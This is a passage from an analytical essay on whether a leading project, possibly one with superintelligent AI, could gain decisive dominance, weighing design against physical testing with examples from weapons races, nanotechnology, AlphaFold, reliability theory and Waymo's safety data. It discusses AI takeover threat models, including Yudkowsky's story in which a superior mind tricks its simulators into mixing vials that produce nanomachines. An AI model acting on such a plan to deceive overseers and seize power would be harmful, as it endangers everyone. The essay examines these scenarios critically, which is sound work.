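Bostrom thinks they could be enough if progress accelerates sharply. A project that starts just behind the leader may be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. As in the two-car picture, the gap in time stays fixed while the gap in ability grows, so Kokotajlo's correction applies here too. The argument works if the leader's acceleration comes from its own discoveries, but fails if most of it comes from research that both projects can use.

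Longer leads exist in business, but they are hard to interpret. Kokotajlo asked for examples in *How common is it for one entity to have a 3+ year technological lead on its nearest competitor?*. One respondent said it is important to distinguish a technological lead from ineffective competition, and gave database engines as an example. A company may be years ahead because nobody capable has tried to catch it, and its lead could disappear soon after a capable competitor tries. The Cold War races are more informative because both sides were trying hard.

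Alexander argues that most technologies have no race to win. Electricity, cars and computers went through many small improvements between the first prototype and widespread use. Their pioneers got rich, but the balance of power stayed about the same, and today every developed country has all three. He treats nuclear weapons as an exception because a country either has them or doesn't. When the United States built stealth bombers, by contrast, its enemies had planes that were only slightly worse. He expects AI to resemble the bomber in all but the most extreme scenarios. A country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI and could steal what it lacked.

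His examples show that pioneers seldom keep a technology to themselves for long. They are weaker evidence against Kokotajlo's claim that a lead equivalent to 30 years would be decisive, because no country was ever 30 years ahead of all the other industrial powers in electricity or cars.

### Whether hard engineering slows followers more

Alexander assumes that a follower can simply steal the technology and catch up. But if hard engineering slows followers' copying as well as the leader's progress, the leader may keep its advantage.

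Bostrom argued that even with software, which seems easy to copy, a project with access to a rival's code might still need months to change its approach. One of Grace's readers asked why the project couldn't run the code at once. Another answered that the project might take a while to admit that the rival's technology was better, and that the code might need different computing equipment.

Weapons are hard to copy because so much of the skill needed to build them is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that imitation is now far harder. They therefore reject the common assumption that rising powers can cheaply copy the research of advanced ones. A modern fighter has a huge number of parts that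 affect one another, and a small flaw in one can spoil the performance of the whole aircraft. The people who know how to find and fix such flaws learned it by working on earlier aircraft, and stolen blueprints contain only part of what they know.

Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched British battleships. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every earlier battleship, in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service less than three years later. China had a much harder time with stealth fighters, despite espionage and access to a global market in components.

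An American prototype of the F-22 stealth fighter first flew in 1990, and the aircraft entered service in 2005. China's J-20 first flew in 2011. Counting from first flights, the lead time was about 20 years and the fielding time about 15, so the lead lasted long enough for the United States to field the F-22. The United States still gained nothing close to decisive dominance. It bought fewer than 200 F-22s, and no fighter can neutralise a nuclear arsenal. China was also much poorer in 1990 than in 2011, so the technology's complexity can't account for the whole gap.

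The history of the atomic bomb suggests that followers struggle even with stolen designs. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make a bomb. The Manhattan Project had needed about three years from the time the army took charge. Spying could not remove the need to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants, which the Soviet Union had to do after a ruinous war.

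Michael Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains why some military innovations spread faster than others by looking at how much money they take and how far an organisation has to change to use them. An expensive weapon that fits existing habits spreads to whichever states can pay. One that requires new kinds of training, careers and tactics spreads more slowly, so the states that master it early keep their advantage for longer.

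But the first to master a technology need not be its inventors. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War, while the United States and Japan did more to make it the main weapon of naval war. Those who practise most gain the most tacit knowledge, and a rival with more money, or fewer old habits to unlearn, may soon have more practice than the pioneer.

Followers can also avoid much of the work of finding innovations by learning from the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how knowledge could reach AI laboratories that have less computing power than the leaders, as researchers gossip or change jobs and outsiders reconstruct methods from public information. A breakthrough also proves that something is possible, so other laboratories may try harder to repeat it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister became the first person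 to run a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and another runner did it about six weeks later.

A leader's failures can be as useful to its rivals as its successes. After metal fatigue destroyed two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in service, every other manufacturer knew to guard against it. The lesson spread because the crashes were public and investigators published what they found. When a secret weapon fails on a test range, rivals may never hear of it and may have to repeat the mistake. A leader that keeps its work secret therefore also keeps rivals from learning what doesn't work, which may be much of what it knows about a complex machine.

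Engineering difficulty can lengthen both lead time and fielding time, and it helps the leader only if it delays the rivals more than it delays the leader. Suppose a leader is 6 months ahead and expects to need 12 months to field its weapon, but the work is harder than expected and fielding takes 24 months. If rivals can copy most of the solutions, the difficulty might delay their first working version by only 3 months. The lead would then be 9 months, and the leader would be further from dominance than before. If the solutions depend on tacit knowledge, the same difficulty might delay rivals by 24 months. The lead would then be 30 months, and the leader would finish fielding its weapon before the rivals have a working version.

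Whether rivals catch up with the leader depends on how much of its work they can see, how much of it they can copy without practice, and whether they already have the factories. Knowing that a technology is hard to build isn't enough to predict the outcome. Germany had the shipyards and the experience to build its own dreadnoughts. China could learn what a stealth fighter looked like and how it was supposed to perform, but it still had to learn how to build one.

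## The case that better design can replace trials

If a machine worked the first time anyone ran it, its inventor would need no time for debugging and rivals would have no failures to learn from. Even a lead of a few months might then be decisive. Some writers think designers can get close to this, because engineers run a machine to find out what they could not work out beforehand, and a better designer, human or artificial, has less to find out.

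Suppose one bad part in a million is making a machine fail. An engineer who checks the parts one at a time will need about 500,000 checks on average. An engineer who understands the machine well enough to test half of it at once, then half of the faulty half, and so on, will find the part in 20 tests. Nobody can reliably find it in fewer yes-or-no tests without already having reason to suspect some parts more than others. Understanding how a machine works can therefore replace a great many trials, but it can't replace all of them without other knowledge about where the fault is likely to be.

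### Designing before anyone can build

In *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology, Drexler argued that people can design products long before they have the machines to build them, which he called "design-ahead". Engineers could use ordinary computers to design products for an assembler, so that a stock of designs would be ready when the first assembler worked. He expected automated engineering to bring the breakthrough sooner and to make the advance that followed it larger.

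His model was spaceflight. Hermann Oberth and Robert Goddard knew enough about fuel, engines and structures to calculate that rockets could reach space, decades before any did. They were right, but later engineers could not use their calculations to predict which parts of a particular rocket would fail. The type of Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik failed in flight in May and July 1957 before its first successful flight in August.

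Drexler also describes a success whose trials all ran on a computer. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, entered the national tournament of *Traveller TCS*, a war game in which players design fleets following two hundred pages of rules. Each night his program EURISKO designed fleets and tested them in simulated battles, and each morning Lenat threw out the poor ones. He credited the program with about 40% of the result. No one involved had ever played the game, but their fleet won every round, and a very different fleet won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat's simulator could match the tournament because the game's designers had written down every rule that mattered, but engineers have no such rulebook for a new machine.

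Drexler thought they would come closer to having one for molecular machines. He imagined an AI system the size of a coffee mug that does a year of a human engineer's design work every ten seconds. He accepted that experiments would slow it down, but by less than people might expect. Engineers run so many tests today because bulk materials are hard to predict. Nobody can say exactly how a new alloy will behave after being forged and bent ten million times, because tiny cracks weaken it in ways that depend on the details of processing. Assemblers would build to precise specifications, so designers would run experiments only when these were faster or cheaper than calculation, or, more rarely, when basic knowledge was missing. The experiments would also be quick, since assemblers could build small equipment in minutes and run a million ordinary experiments at once.

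These savings come only once assemblers work. Whoever builds the first one has to use ordinary laboratories and wait for ordinary deliveries. This might still favour the leader, who could spend decades reaching a first assembler and then deploy its products within weeks.

Hanson thinks Drexler assumed this suddenness without arguing for it. In *My Critique of Drexler*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he praises Drexler's engineering and agrees that physical law allows far better manufacturing. But calculations from physical law can show only that such manufacturing is possible, not how soon anyone will achieve it. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10–30% of the way to full nanotechnology in 27 years, with no noticeable acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. One reader replied that this was a fair estimate if humans did the work, but that it would be reasonable to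 expect acceleration if machine intelligence played a large role.

Hanson also points out that modern jets can circle the world quickly, but this did not mean that the first nation with any industry could take over the world. A mature technology can be overwhelming even if its early versions are not. Design-ahead would bring dominance only if the stored designs suited the crude machines that come first, and the designers would have to guess what those machines could do.

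### Mistakes in a preliminary design

Freitas and Merkle accept that some part of any early design will almost certainly prove unworkable, but they deny that this makes the design worthless, because engineers can usually meet the same need in several ways. They borrow Drexler's example of a machine with five essential subsystems: a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall. Suppose each subsystem has ten possible designs, each with an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that all ten designs for a given subsystem fail is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the chance that every subsystem has at least one working design is (1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵, or about 99.5%.

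This near-certainty depends on the designs failing independently of one another. If each subsystem also had a 10% chance of some hidden problem that ruined all ten of its designs, the machine's chance would drop to about 59%. Even a 99.5% chance means only that a working combination probably exists, and engineers still have to find it. If they can test each subsystem separately, they will need about two tests for each, or ten in all. If they can test only complete machines, a randomly chosen combination will work once in 32 times, and a failure won't show them which subsystem caused it.

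Freitas and Merkle also hold that designing something nobody can yet build can speed up its development. They applied this view in the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research project that began in the early 2000s and whose members hoped for commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its theorists designed a tool tip to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Their calculations exposed some faults without a physical trial. For example, two loaded tips tended to fuse if they met. In one set of simulations, a tip containing germanium failed to deposit the atoms four times out of five, but it was reliable in a later, more detailed simulation.

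Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham, the only experimentalists in the project, then tried working with diamond. After ten months they had only a few blurred images of the surface. On silicon, an experimenter can often restore a misshapen microscope probe by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the probe to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. They switched to silicon and did much better, though they never built anything like an assembler. The fact that another material was available fits Freitas and Merkle's argument, but the work on diamond failed because of a problem with the instruments that years of designing tool tips had not revealed.

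### How much a designer can infer from little data

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate what a better mind could learn from the data it already has. He makes the point in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and people like Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to flicker at one bit per second. After six weeks, people have about four million bits, which seem to form a picture, and ten years later they receive another. Physicists compare the two, infer that they show objects moving in five dimensions, and work out equations for the motion. The third picture forces them to make major changes to their theory, but the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as they expect.

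The senders turn out to be rather stupid beings who are running humanity as a simulation. People read a handful of the senders' physics papers and learn far more from the experiments than the senders did. They solve the senders' version of protein folding and do some engineering in simulation. They then carry out much the same plan that Sokolsky criticised, tricking one of the senders into mixing vials that produce nanomachines. This takes humanity half a billion years, which is three days for the senders.

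Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that there is a limit, because a single bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But he thinks this limit is far above anything people have achieved.

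*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argues that three webcam frames would not be enough to deduce either Einstein's theory or Newton's. For an apple near the ground, the two theories differ by about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky had made the weaker claim that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one. Both could be right, because a clever enough mind might think of the theory very early and still need other measurements before preferring it to Newton's. Einstein could test his theory against an already measured oddity in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919 to check his prediction about the bending of starlight.

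Debugging requires choosing between hypotheses as well as thinking of them. A brilliant engineer could list every way a new machine might fail, but would still have to find out which of those faults it has. Old data sometimes contains the answer, as it did for Mercury. In Yudkowsky's story, the senders had already done the experiments, and their vials work the first time because he chose that outcome, so their success isn't evidence that a real design would work without trials.

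### Why experiments take time

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he quotes a version of the same plan in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding in a few hours and has a nanodevice in two days. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading existing research, because researchers still have to produce the necessary data, and cells grow at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than nature, but someone has to check them against the real thing, which can't be hurried.

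Kelly expects AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, and his examples are among the slowest subjects to study. Researchers may have to wait decades to see how a treatment affects ageing. A group seeking dominance could choose to work on something that completes its whole cycle in a second. It could also run many tests at once, as long as none depended on another's result.

Testing causes the most delay when tests have to follow one another. Suppose that fielding a weapon takes ten years, seven for design and three for physical tests. A designer who works 100 times faster would cut the design time to 0.07 years and the whole project to about 3.1 years, which is only 3.3 times faster. Even an infinitely fast designer would need three years. A designer who also made some of the tests unnecessary would speed up the project by a much larger factor.

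| Share of the tests still needed | Testing (years) | Total with design 100 times faster (years) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 3.07 | 3.3 times |
| Half | 1.5 | 1.57 | 6.4 times |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 0.37 | 27 times |
| None | 0 | 0.07 | 143 times |

If the leader is two years ahead, it has to eliminate a little over a third of the tests to field the weapon before its rival has a working version. Kelly is right that no amount of faster thinking can substitute for eliminating those tests, but his argument doesn't show how many tests a designer with more understanding could skip.

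### The limits of simulation

To skip a physical test, a designer needs a calculation that can take its place. Physicists already have the equation they need, in principle, for most materials: the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave. But every electron affects every other, so the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of electrons. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. To describe their full joint state on a grid of only ten points in each direction, a computer would have to store 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

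Physicists therefore use approximations, and the accurate ones are slow. With one common method, simulating ten times as many electrons takes 1,000 times as long. If a supercomputer needs a minute for 100 electrons, it will need about two years for 10,000. With a more accurate method, the same machine might need 100 minutes for 100 electrons and 19,000 years for 10,000. Even this method has noticeable errors. Diamond is an extremely simple crystal, but the method's value for its band gap, a basic electrical property, was off by about 8% in results that van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev published in 2006.

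A superintelligent physicist might find much better approximations, and quantum computers might eventually handle some of these problems, but a fast and accurate method may not exist for every problem. A designer would also need to know what was in the actual sample, because two blocks of silicon with different impurities behave differently. The designer couldn't work out from equations alone which impurities got into a particular block.

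However, simulation can save trials without being exact. Materials scientists often start with a thousand candidates, discard 90% of them with a rough calculation and 90% of the rest with a slower one, then make the last ten in a laboratory. An error of 8% hardly matters for discarding bad candidates, though it matters a great deal if the first physical version has to work.

### AlphaFold and the trials it saved

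Protein folding appears both in Yudkowsky's story and in the scenario that Kelly mocks, and it has since become the main test of whether calculation can replace experiment. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of them about as accurately as experimenters could measure them. Two years later, Yudkowsky said that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve the problem without planet-sized computers, and that this objection became less common after AlphaFold.

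AlphaFold shows that a hard equation need not be an obstacle, because the program never solves it. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, so it avoided new trials by learning from the results of earlier ones. The designer of a radically new machine would have no such record to learn from, although a designer working with proteins could use the same structures.

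AlphaFold's predictions haven't made laboratories unnecessary. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared them with experimental data and found that even very confident predictions sometimes had the wrong overall shape or wrong details. They concluded, in the paper's title, that *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*.

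Predicting the shape of a natural protein is also easier than designing a new one that does a job. Many researchers design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, and publish how many designs they had to test. Cao and colleagues (2022), who designed binders without AlphaFold-style AI, tested between 15,000 and 100,000 designs for each target. Watson and colleagues (2023) used an AI system called RFdiffusion and tested 95 designs for each of five targets, of which 19% worked. Pacesa and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, used AlphaFold 2 itself to create designs. On average, 46% of them worked, with a range of 10% to 100% depending on the target. The company Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that its Chai-2 model had designed antibodies for 52 targets. It tested at most 20 designs for each target, and at least one worked for half of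 the targets.

Within three years, the number of designs that researchers had to test for many targets fell from tens of thousands to 20 or fewer. This is the best evidence that better design can replace trials. Testing time fell much less, though, because Cao and colleagues had tested their thousands of designs together, in pools of yeast cells. Testing 20 designs instead of 50,000 is cheaper, but a laboratory still has to make the proteins and measure whether they bind.

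A binder is also only a component. Turning one into a drug requires finding out what it does in the human body, where designers have much less information to work with. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported a trial of rentosertib, a conventional small-molecule drug for a lung disease that Insilico Medicine found with AI. They gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and better design could not have shortened that period. The results were promising, but the trial was too small to establish that the drug works.

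The evidence is weaker for materials. Zeni and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, described MatterGen, an AI system that proposes new crystals with chosen properties. They made one of these crystals in a laboratory and measured its resistance to compression at 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the 200 they had asked for. That is impressively close, but they could not have known about the shortfall without making the crystal, and one material is too few to estimate how many trials the method saves.

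### When one group controls its own supplies and research

Yudkowsky thinks a race becomes unstable once one group controls both its supply chain and its research. Such a group can put every gain into its next round of work without helping anyone else, which ends the sharing that keeps rivals level.

Suppose two countries start out equal, then one becomes self-contained and doubles its capacity every month while the other doubles once a year. After six months, the first has 64 times its original capacity and the second has about 1.4 times, a ratio of about 45 to 1. In a passage Hanson quotes, Drexler expects nanotechnology to make development so fast that even an ordinary lead would produce a much greater difference in power than it has in the past.

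A self-contained group still has to wait for its own trials. If each doubling of its capacity requires a new generation of chips, and chips take 14 to 24 weeks to make, it can double only two or three times a year. After a year it would have two to four times its rival's capacity, not thousands of times. So a group that controls its own supplies and research can quickly make a race unstable only if it needs few trials or can run them fast. AI systems that do AI research are the usual example, because they can run many of their trials on computers.

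### Where the three positions part

People who expect debugging to prevent dominance and people who expect design to replace debugging disagree most about how many trials a new weapon needs. In binder design, the number of trials needed fell a thousandfold in a few years, but this was for one kind of component, in a field with an enormous record of earlier results. A weapon made of many new parts would have no record of how those parts behave together. The argument that a leader can dominate without a jump doesn't require fewer trials, as long as the leader stays ahead long enough to run them.

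Kelly and Drexler also disagree about how fast trials can run. Kelly is thinking of experiments on cells and in colliders, while Drexler is thinking of tiny arms that move a million times a second. Neither pace applies to every technology, and a leader may be able to choose a technology that is quick to test. But the leader also has to know that its weapon works against whatever defences its rivals already have, and it can't test that fully without a war.

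Better design tools help a leader most when its rivals don't have them, and so far they have spread quickly. DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2, and anyone can download BindCraft. When DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it held back the code, but Chai Discovery released a comparable model four months later. If a weapon's designers depended on tools like these, their rivals would soon skip the same trials.

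## How much testing a complex system needs

A team tests a new machine to find its faults, to learn whether it is reliable enough to use, and to try out improvements. Each purpose takes a different amount of testing, which can be roughly estimated from reliability theory. These estimates can be compared with the leads in past technology races, which ranged from a few months to a few years.

### A limit on how long debugging takes

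In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield worked out how unreliable a program can still be after a given amount of use. They assumed that each fault causes failures at its own steady rate, that engineers remove a fault the first time it causes a failure, and that removing one fault doesn't affect the others.

If a fault causes x failures per hour, the chance that it causes none in t hours of testing, and so remains in the system, is e⁻ˣᵗ, where e is about 2.718. A remaining fault adds x to the system's failure rate and a removed fault adds nothing, so on average the fault adds x·e⁻ˣᵗ. The table gives this amount for different faults after 1,000 hours of testing.

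| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance that it survives the testing | What it adds on average (failures per million hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| Every 1,000 hours | 37% | 368 |
| Every 10,000 hours | 90% | 90 |
| Every 100,000 hours | 99% | 10 |

Faults of intermediate frequency do the most harm after testing, because testing almost always finds common faults and very rare ones hardly ever cause a failure. A fault that causes failures at rate x adds an average of x·e⁻ˣᵗ to the failure rate after testing for time t. The slope of this expression with respect to x is (1 − xt)·e⁻ˣᵗ, which is zero when x = 1/t. At that rate the fault adds 1/(et), the most any fault can add on average, so a system that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et).

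Suppose a new weapon's control system has 1,000 faults, and its owner wants a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours. Reaching that takes at most 1,000 × 1,000 / e, or about 368,000 hours of testing. That is 42 years on one machine, or 37 hours on 10,000 copies running at once.

Far less testing may be enough, because this figure assumes the worst case, in which each of the 1,000 faults causes a failure only once in 368,000 hours. Such a system would run for 368 hours between failures from the start, and 42 years of testing would make it less than three times as reliable. The first version of a new machine usually fails much more often than that, so some of its faults must cause failures often, and testing exposes those faults quickly. If each of the 1,000 faults caused a failure once an hour, a single day of testing would almost certainly expose them all.

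Bishop and Bloomfield also give a less pessimistic formula that uses a system's measured initial failure rate. It assumes that the faults' rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves. For a system with 1,000 faults that initially fails once an hour, the formula lowers the estimate from 368,000 hours to about 63,000, or seven years on one machine. They checked the formula against records from a telephone exchange that at first failed about once a day. The predictions were right to within a factor of three until the exchange was failing about once a year.

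The 37 hours of testing on 10,000 copies exclude repair time, because in the model engineers fix every fault immediately. In the worst case, they would have to diagnose and repair about 632 faults in those 37 hours, or 17 an hour. If a team needed a day for each fault and took them one at a time, the repairs would last about 632 days. Extra copies can make testing almost instantaneous without shortening the repairs. Programs can be tested this way because copying them is nearly free, but nobody can build 10,000 copies of an untested warship.

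Engineers may also need several failures to identify a fault, and their repairs may introduce new ones. If a fault has to cause three failures before engineers can identify it, the limit triples, from 42 years to 126. Bishop and Bloomfield show that a repair that swaps one fault for another matters little in the long run, because the same limit applies to the new fault from the day it appears. Repairs that keep adding faults matter more: if half of all repairs introduced a new one, engineers would eventually have to remove 2,000 faults instead of 1,000.

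A bigger weakness is that nobody knows N. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) points out that the limit no longer holds if engineers find more faults than they had estimated. Bishop and Bloomfield compared their limit with several sets of records and found that it mostly held over the long term, but they chose N with hindsight, using the number of faults found or one and a half times that number. Makers of ordinary software can estimate N from the program's length and their experience with similar programs, but makers of a radically new machine have no similar machines to go by.

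Since the limit is proportional to N, careful design saves testing time. A designer who left 10 faults in the control system instead of 1,000 would reduce the 42 years to five months. This supports the view that better design can replace trials, even if the designer still makes some mistakes.

On the other hand, 1,000 hours between failures is a modest target, because a system that averages that has only a 37% chance of getting through any particular 1,000 hours without failing. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* extends Bishop and Bloomfield's theory to the chance of surviving a further period of use. To have a 95% chance of lasting through a 1,000-hour campaign, the system with 1,000 faults would need up to 7.2 million hours of testing, which would take about 820 years on one machine or a month on 10,000 copies.

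### Showing that failures are rare

After removing faults from a system, the owner still has to run it many times and count the failures to find out how reliable it has become. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, a run of 299 successes would happen less than 5% of the time. An owner who sees 299 successes in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For small p, showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p successes in a row.

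Many weapons don't need much testing. An army that will accept one dud missile in ten needs only 29 successful test shots in a row. But decisive dominance may require a country to disarm a nuclear rival, and a single surviving warhead could destroy a city. If the rival has 1,000 warheads and the attacker wants a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attack on each warhead can fail no more than about once in 20,000 tries. Showing that reliability would take about 58,000 successful trials in a row.

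Firing two missiles at each warhead reduces this to about 420 trials if the missiles fail independently. But a shared design fault could make both fail. A run of 420 successful trials would show only that such faults cause fewer than about one attack in 140 to fail, which could still leave seven warheads intact.

A failure during the trials raises the number of trials needed. Suppose the owner needs 299 successes and the system fails on its 100th trial. After repairing the fault, the owner could discard the earlier results and start again, which would take 299 more trials. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a proof by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep counting the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing. The owner would then need 473 trials altogether, or 373 more.

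The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, which calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, their makers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

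Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because a company would have to observe about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would mean driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Google, the leader at the time, had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that makers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before they went on sale.

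Google's project later became the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the 275 million miles in RAND's simpler calculation. Waymo still does not claim a lower death rate than human drivers, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. RAND also assumed there would be no deaths over that distance, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

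For more common events the evidence is much stronger. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone over the same distance on the same kinds of streets, while its cars had about 3. Its cars also had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury. These are the company's own comparisons, and they leave out motorways and snow, but other researchers have found something similar. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared crashes that a person would normally report to the police and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

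That result is based on only 64 driverless crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The differences between cities are therefore uncertain. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported results ranging from 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix to slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small.

The amount of testing needed also depends on how much better the new system is. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that proving a 20% improvement in the death rate would take 5 billion miles of driving, though it criticises such estimates for using statistics that are inaccurate when crashes are few. A car with 95% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have an 86% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so its makers could probably show that it was no worse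 than people in about a twentieth of the 5 billion miles. Similarly, showing that a weapon is better than its rivals takes fewer trials if it is overwhelmingly better than if it is only slightly better.

The formula also ignores everything engineers know before the trials begin. A researcher who had worked on RAND's problem made this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to those reasons. Suppose engineers are already 90% sure that a system almost never fails, and believe that if they are wrong, its failure rate is p. To become 95% sure, they need only about 0.75/p trials without a failure, a quarter of the usual number.

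But being sure in advance is risky if the machine is the first of its kind. Even an assumption meant to be cautious can mislead. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the most pessimistic starting assumption for one measure of reliability can be too optimistic for another.

Waymo began carrying passengers before it had proof about its cars' fatality rate, and those trips gave it most of its evidence. At the rate of over 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in an earlier update, RAND's 275 million miles take about 16 months, and the 8.8 billion take 42 years. A group developing a secret weapon can't gather evidence from customers' use. It could field the weapon without knowing how reliable it is, and the weapon might turn out to be reliable enough. But if a government used the weapon to try to disarm a nuclear rival and it failed, the rival could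 retaliate against that government's cities.

### Why connected parts slow improvement

Engineers also use trials to make a working machine cheaper or better. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models how fast such improvement happens when engineers try changes at random and keep the ones that help.

The model describes a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part also changes the cost of the parts that depend on it. At each attempt:

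1. The engineers pick a part at random.
2. They identify every part that the change affects, including the part itself. Call the number of these parts d.
3. Each of the d parts gets a new random cost.
4. The engineers keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

Suppose each attempt to improve a part produces a version whose cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the part currently costs 0.5, half of all attempts will improve it. At 0.01, only one attempt in a hundred will. Each improvement therefore takes longer to find as the part gets cheaper, and the cost ends up falling in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts.

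A change that affects five parts succeeds only if their new costs add up to less than the old total. Each time the cost halves, the next attempt becomes 32 (2⁵) times less likely to succeed. In general, the cost falls in proportion to t^(−1/(γd)), where t is the number of attempts, d is the number of parts each change affects, and γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part. Both the single-part example and the table use γ = 1. The table shows how quickly the required number of attempts grows with d.

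| Parts affected by each change (d) | Attempts needed to halve the cost, as a multiple of those made so far | Attempts needed to cut it to a tenth | Cost for a group with ten times its rival's attempts, as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 | 63% |

The total number of parts does not affect the long-run rate of improvement. A machine with a million parts can improve as fast as one with ten, although it takes longer to reach that rate, provided that each change affects the same small number of parts in both. Designers can therefore reduce the trials needed later by keeping parts independent of one another. If they cut d, the number of parts each change affects, from five to two, a tenfold improvement takes 100 times as many attempts instead of 100,000 times.

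The last column helps show whether a leader can pull away from a rival. If parts are independent, a group that has made ten times as many attempts as its rival has a tenth of the rival's costs. If each change affects five parts, the leader's costs are still 63% of the rival's. A head start in trials therefore gives the smallest cost advantage where trial and error is slowest. This assumes that both groups search blindly and that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower could copy the leader's design, its costs would be even closer to the leader's.

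McNerney and colleagues described the model in terms of cost, but it applies to any quantity that adds up across the parts. If a machine stops whenever any part fails, its failure rate is the sum of its parts' failure rates, so the model may also describe how trial and error makes such a machine more reliable.

In real designs, some parts have many more connections than others and become bottlenecks, because changes that affect them rarely succeed. If one part is much harder to improve than the rest, it comes to account for most of the technology's cost. The technology then barely improves for a long time, until a lucky change to that part suddenly makes the whole technology much better. Trial and error can therefore produce jumps as well as steady progress, and one group may get lucky well before its rivals do.

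The model can be compared with experience curves, which plot a product's cost against the total number produced. T. P. Wright published an influential study of aircraft costs in 1936, and researchers have since drawn such curves for many products, including solar cells and transistors. Typically, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 20%. At that rate, total production has to grow by a factor of about 8.6 to halve the cost. The model gives a similar factor, 8, when γd is 3.

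This agreement supports the model only weakly. A γd of 3 could mean each change affects three parts, or that the parts are independent and hard to improve, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that γ is difficult to measure separately. Total production is also only a stand-in for the number of attempts, and some researchers think costs depend on time or the current rate of production instead. McNerney and colleagues proposed a better test, which is to count the connections in many real designs and check whether the more connected ones improved more slowly.

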